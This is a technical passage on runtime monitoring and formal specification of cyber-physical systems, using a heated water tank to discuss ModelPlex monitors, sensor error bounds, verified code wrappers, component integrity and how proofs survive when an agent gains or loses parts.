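The contracts still describe a model of the tank. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes that renaming a verified file from "bouncing ball" to "car" does not make any car safer. Somebody has to show that the model fits the equipment, and a second model can't settle this because it would need the same check. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) instead check the model against measurements from the running system.

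They start from a finished safety proof in differential dynamic logic. Besides [α]P, which covers every run of the program α, the logic has the formula ⟨α⟩P, which means that P holds after at least one run. If x stands for the measured quantities at one moment and x⁺ for their values at the next, then

⟨α⟩(x = x⁺)

means that the model could have gone from the first measurement to the second. Working this out while a machine is running would take too long. The KeYmaera X prover therefore reduces the formula to ordinary arithmetic beforehand and proves that the arithmetic implies it. During operation, a runtime monitor only has to put in the numbers. If the result is true, the safety proof covers what has just happened.

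Such a monitor can expose a false assumption in a model of a bouncing ball. The model assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces, so a real ball, which does lose speed, fails the check. The real ball still never rises above its starting height, as was proved for the model. An alarm means that the proof no longer applies, but the system may still be safe.

The tank needs two checks. The first looks at each command before it reaches the relay and passes it if it is "no heat" or if the latest reading is below 57.5 °C. The second compares successive readings with the physics. Let h be 1 for a minute with a heat command and 0 otherwise. According to the model, the water warms by at most 1.43h °C in that minute. The monitor only has the readings s and s⁺, so it has to test whether any true temperatures within 1 °C of them would fit the model. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime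 Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, extended their method to inexact sensors in this way. For the tank, the test comes down to

s⁺ − s ≤ 1.43h + 2,

because the first reading may be 1 °C too low and the second 1 °C too high. A rise of more than 3.43 °C in a minute of heating therefore proves that at least one assumption is false, as does a rise of more than 2 °C in a minute without heating. It doesn't show which assumption. There may be too little water, a second heater, or a sensor that is worse than its maker claims.

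### What the tank's monitor misses

A tank with 10 kg of water warms by 2.86 °C in a minute of heating, twice as much as the model allows. If the first reading is 1 °C too high and the second 1 °C too low, the readings rise by only 0.86 °C and the check passes. One minute at full power is certain to raise the alarm only if the tank holds less than about 5.3 kg.

The water can also pass 60 °C without an alarm. Suppose the 10 kg of water is at 57.4 °C and the sensor reads it exactly. The program commands heat, and a minute later the water is at about 60.3 °C. If the sensor now reads 1 °C low, its reading has risen from 57.4 to 59.3 °C, which the monitor accepts.

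An alarm would have come too late anyway. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback controller can make up for a bad command, because it can replace the command before anything physical happens. Their matching theorem about physical deviations requires the fallback to act at the start of the step in which the deviation occurs, but the monitor detects the deviation only at the end of that step, when the water is already hot.

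Comparing only neighbouring readings also lets small deviations add up. If Δ is the sensor's largest error, then after n steps the true value can differ from the prediction by up to 2Δ(n + 1) without an alarm. For the tank, that is 22 °C after ten minutes. A better monitor tracks the range of true values that fits all the readings so far. With 10 kg of water, it raises an alarm by the third minute of continuous heating, because the readings have then risen by at least 6.6 °C and the model allows at most 6.3 °C.

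If heating began at 20 °C, the water is still below 30 °C when that alarm comes, which leaves plenty of time to act. The improved monitor is less help when the water is already hot. The heater then runs for only a minute at a time, and the water cools in between by an amount the model doesn't limit, so the surplus may never grow large enough to be a proof. A drain valve that always leaves 20 kg in the tank protects the owner better than either monitor.

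All these results assume that the sensor's error never exceeds Δ. A sensor hanging in air at a steady 20 °C would pass every check, since the model limits how fast the temperature can rise but not how slowly. When Mitsch and Platzer simulated a water tank with random sensor errors within the permitted range, about 6% of the steps that the monitor passed didn't fit the model.

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes an agent that keeps several plausible models, takes only actions that are safe in all of them, and discards a model when its predictions fail. The heating program could start with one model for 20 kg of water and one for 100 kg, and use the lower setting of 57.5 °C. If the heater always delivers its full 2 kW and losses are negligible, four minutes of continuous heating are enough to rule out the 20 kg model when the tank is full. The program could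 then use a setting of up to about 58.7 °C. But this method is safe only as long as at least one of the remaining models is right, and a plumber can make a discarded model right again by opening the drain.

### From the proof to machine code

Mitsch and Platzer's monitors are formulas about exact real numbers, which a processor has to round. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) built a chain of tools that automatically turns a verified model into machine code. In their example, a robot in a corridor may drive at up to a speed V if the nearest obstacle is at least εV away, where ε is the longest time between two decisions. Otherwise it must stop. At half a metre per second with a decision every 0.2 seconds, the required distance is 10 cm.

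The machine code forms a wrapper around a controller that nobody has verified. After checking the starting conditions, it repeats five steps:

1. Get the next command from the controller.
2. Check the command against the model, and replace it with a safe fallback if it fails.
3. Send the command to the actuators.
4. Read the sensors.
5. Check whether the readings fit the model of the physics, and signal an error if they don't.

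To deal with rounding, the wrapper represents each number by an interval certain to contain it. If the tank's reading were between 57.49 and 57.51 °C, the wrapper could not confirm that it was below 57.5 °C, so it would leave the heater off. A compiler with its own correctness proof then translates the wrapper for the processor. According to the project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, the same group later based the method on constructive hybrid games instead, to make it more robust and cover more kinds of model.

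A controller can also run the model directly, without translating it into code. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) describes a trusted interpreter that runs the verified model, so developers don't need separate evidence about generated code, though they do have to trust the interpreter.

Bohrer and colleagues list what users of their chain still have to trust, including about 12,000 lines of code at the core of two proof tools, a hand-written parser, and the software that solves arithmetic problems. They also assume that the unverified controller can't alter the wrapper's memory, but disturbance errors in memory chips can break this isolation. The processor must also follow its instruction set. For the tank, the chain would provide strong evidence for the first of the three contracts, but it would only monitor the other two, with the gaps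 just described.

### Sensors and actuators as part of the world

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, start from the fact that an agent's sensors, policy and actuators are part of the environment's state. An ordinary specification treats a condition such as "the sensor is in the water" as fixed. They call an agent sensitive to a state if that state changes how any of these parts works. For example, a simulated agent might have to keep finding some resource to go on seeing clearly. Orseau and Ring model the extreme case, in which the environment computes the agent. A specification can use the idea more modestly by giving the condition of each part its own variable.

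For the tank, three such variables would be enough: whether the sensor is in the water, whether the relay can open, and whether the program in memory is the one its maker wrote. They describe the parts' integrity, meaning whether they still work as specified. (Christov-Moore and colleagues instead use "integrity" to mean the extent to which an agent avoids states from which it can't recover.) The model also has to state how each variable can change. If the relay can stick closed at any time and nothing else can cut the current, the engineer will find out before the relay sticks that it's impossible to prove the water stays below 60 °C.

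A second relay in series and a meter on the heater's cable would make a proof possible again. If the meter shows current after a "no heat" command, the second relay opens. With the meter read once a minute, a stuck relay can give the water one extra minute of heating, so the setting has to leave room for two minutes instead of one:

60 − 1 − 2 × 1.43 ≈ 56.1 °C.

The owner gives up 1.4 °C and gets protection against a stuck relay. The proof now assumes that the second relay and the meter work, so the specification needs an integrity variable for each, or a reason for omitting it. Adding parts can't remove every such assumption, but it can replace one that fails often with one that fails only if two things go wrong at once. Including a variable in the model also doesn't make it observable, so the readings may not reveal its value.

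The agent's policy can also change, for instance by learning. This is easier to deal with than a faulty relay, because the first check applies to commands in the same way whatever produced them. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* recommends also running the monitor during training, so that the program learns which commands the monitor will block. But the program may then come to rely on the monitor to catch its mistakes.

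### When the agent gains or loses a part

Christov-Moore and colleagues mention agents that grow or lose limbs. Software agents change in a similar way when they gain a new tool. A proof about an agent applies only to particular sets of inputs and outputs, so it no longer covers the agent if those sets change. If an update lets the heating program control a second heater, the program might still command the first one only at readings below 57.5 °C, as its specification requires. But the third contract assumed that only one heater heats the water, which may no longer be true. Losing an output can be just as serious, because a program that can no longer send "no heat" has lost its fallback.

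The specification can forbid such changes. Any output that isn't on the list is then blocked, and the old proof remains valid. But the agent can't use improvements, and the ban may be hard to enforce. If the agent may run code or send messages to people, it can write a new tool or ask somebody to install one. The specification then has to limit what the code can access and what people may do at the agent's request, which is much harder than keeping a list of commands.

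A second option is to allow changes but require a new proof each time. Contracts reduce the work, because a part whose contract refines the old one needs no new proof about the rest of the system. The contract for a 3 kW heater doesn't refine the one for a 2 kW heater, so somebody has to repeat the calculation for the water. A minute of heating can now warm 20 kg of water by up to 2.15 °C, and the highest safe setting falls to about 56.8 °C. Redoing the proof takes a moment for a tank but could take months for an aircraft, and the new part has to stay disconnected until the proof is finished. The specification also has to ensure that somebody notices the change.

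The third option is to prove the requirement for a whole class of interfaces at once. For every interface in the class, the agent together with those sensors and actuators must meet the requirement. If ε is the sensor's largest error in °C, P the total power of all the heaters in kilowatts and M the smallest mass of water in kilograms, a switch-off setting θ is safe when

θ ≤ 60 − ε − 60P / (4.19M).

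A setting of 55.4 °C is then safe for any number of heaters with a total of up to 5 kW, as long as the sensor is accurate to 1 °C and the tank holds at least 20 kg. A household with one 2 kW heater gets water about two degrees cooler than if the setting were chosen for that heater alone. Somebody also has to be able to enforce the limits of the class, because a gas burner under the tank would be outside it. This is easier if everything in the class draws on the same limited source. An electricity supply that can't deliver more than 5 kW limits all the heaters connected to it, and a bank's spending limit covers every tool that pays from the same account, including tools the agent gets later.

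For most equipment, it seems sensible to forbid changes by default and to allow a new part without further proof only if its contract refines the old part's contract. A proof that covers a whole class of parts is worthwhile when parts change often and share a bottleneck.

### A template

A specification for an embedded agent should declare at least the following:

- Measurement points. It should state where each input and output is measured and what each symbol refers to in the world. Shankar and colleagues attach labels to data for this purpose, so that software can detect, for instance, if a program uses an aircraft's air speed where it needs the ground speed.
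- Channels. Besides the intended inputs and outputs, the list should include other influences and the range within which the system can tolerate them, such as room temperature and supply voltage. It should also state how the list may change.
- Assumptions. Each one needs a numerical limit where possible, a reason to believe it, and a person who answers for it. Timing belongs here too. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives the example of an industrial robot whose controller has to meet its specification under a fixed cycle time, a maximum delay on the communication line and an energy budget for each cycle.
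- Monitors. For each assumption, the specification should state what would reveal a failure, how soon, and which failures would go unnoticed.
- Responses. It should state what happens after an alarm, and why that is safe.

Assumptions that an inspector can check at a glance are better than ones that need a long argument. Shankar and colleagues illustrate this with an RAF Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all fourteen people on board. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe close to a fuel tank. The aircraft had a safety case, a written argument that it was safe, but Shankar and colleagues think the document distracted people from the simple rule of keeping fuel away from anything that can ignite it. An assumption about the height of a drain valve is easy to check, since anyone can look at the valve.

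For the tank with two relays, the entries for the main assumptions might look like this:

| Assumption | Who answers for it | What reveals a failure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tank holds at least 20 kg | Installer, who sets the height of the drain valve | Readings rise too fast, though a shortage may not show | Heater off until somebody checks the level |
| The sensor is in the water and accurate to 1 °C | Maker of the sensor; installer | A second thermometer of the same accuracy differs by more than 2 °C | Heater off |
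| The first relay opens when told to | Maker of the relay | The meter shows current after a "no heat" command | The second relay opens |
| The program runs on time | Maker of the program | No new command for 61 seconds | A timer outside the computer opens both relays |
| Nothing else heats the water | Household | A reading rises by more than 2 °C in a minute with no heat command | Alarm to the household; heater off |

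In the first four rows, cutting the current is a safe response because it leaves the water with no source of heat. In the last row, it isn't enough because the other source keeps heating the water. For that case, the specification must either include a different response, such as opening a valve to let in cold water, or state that the household must act.
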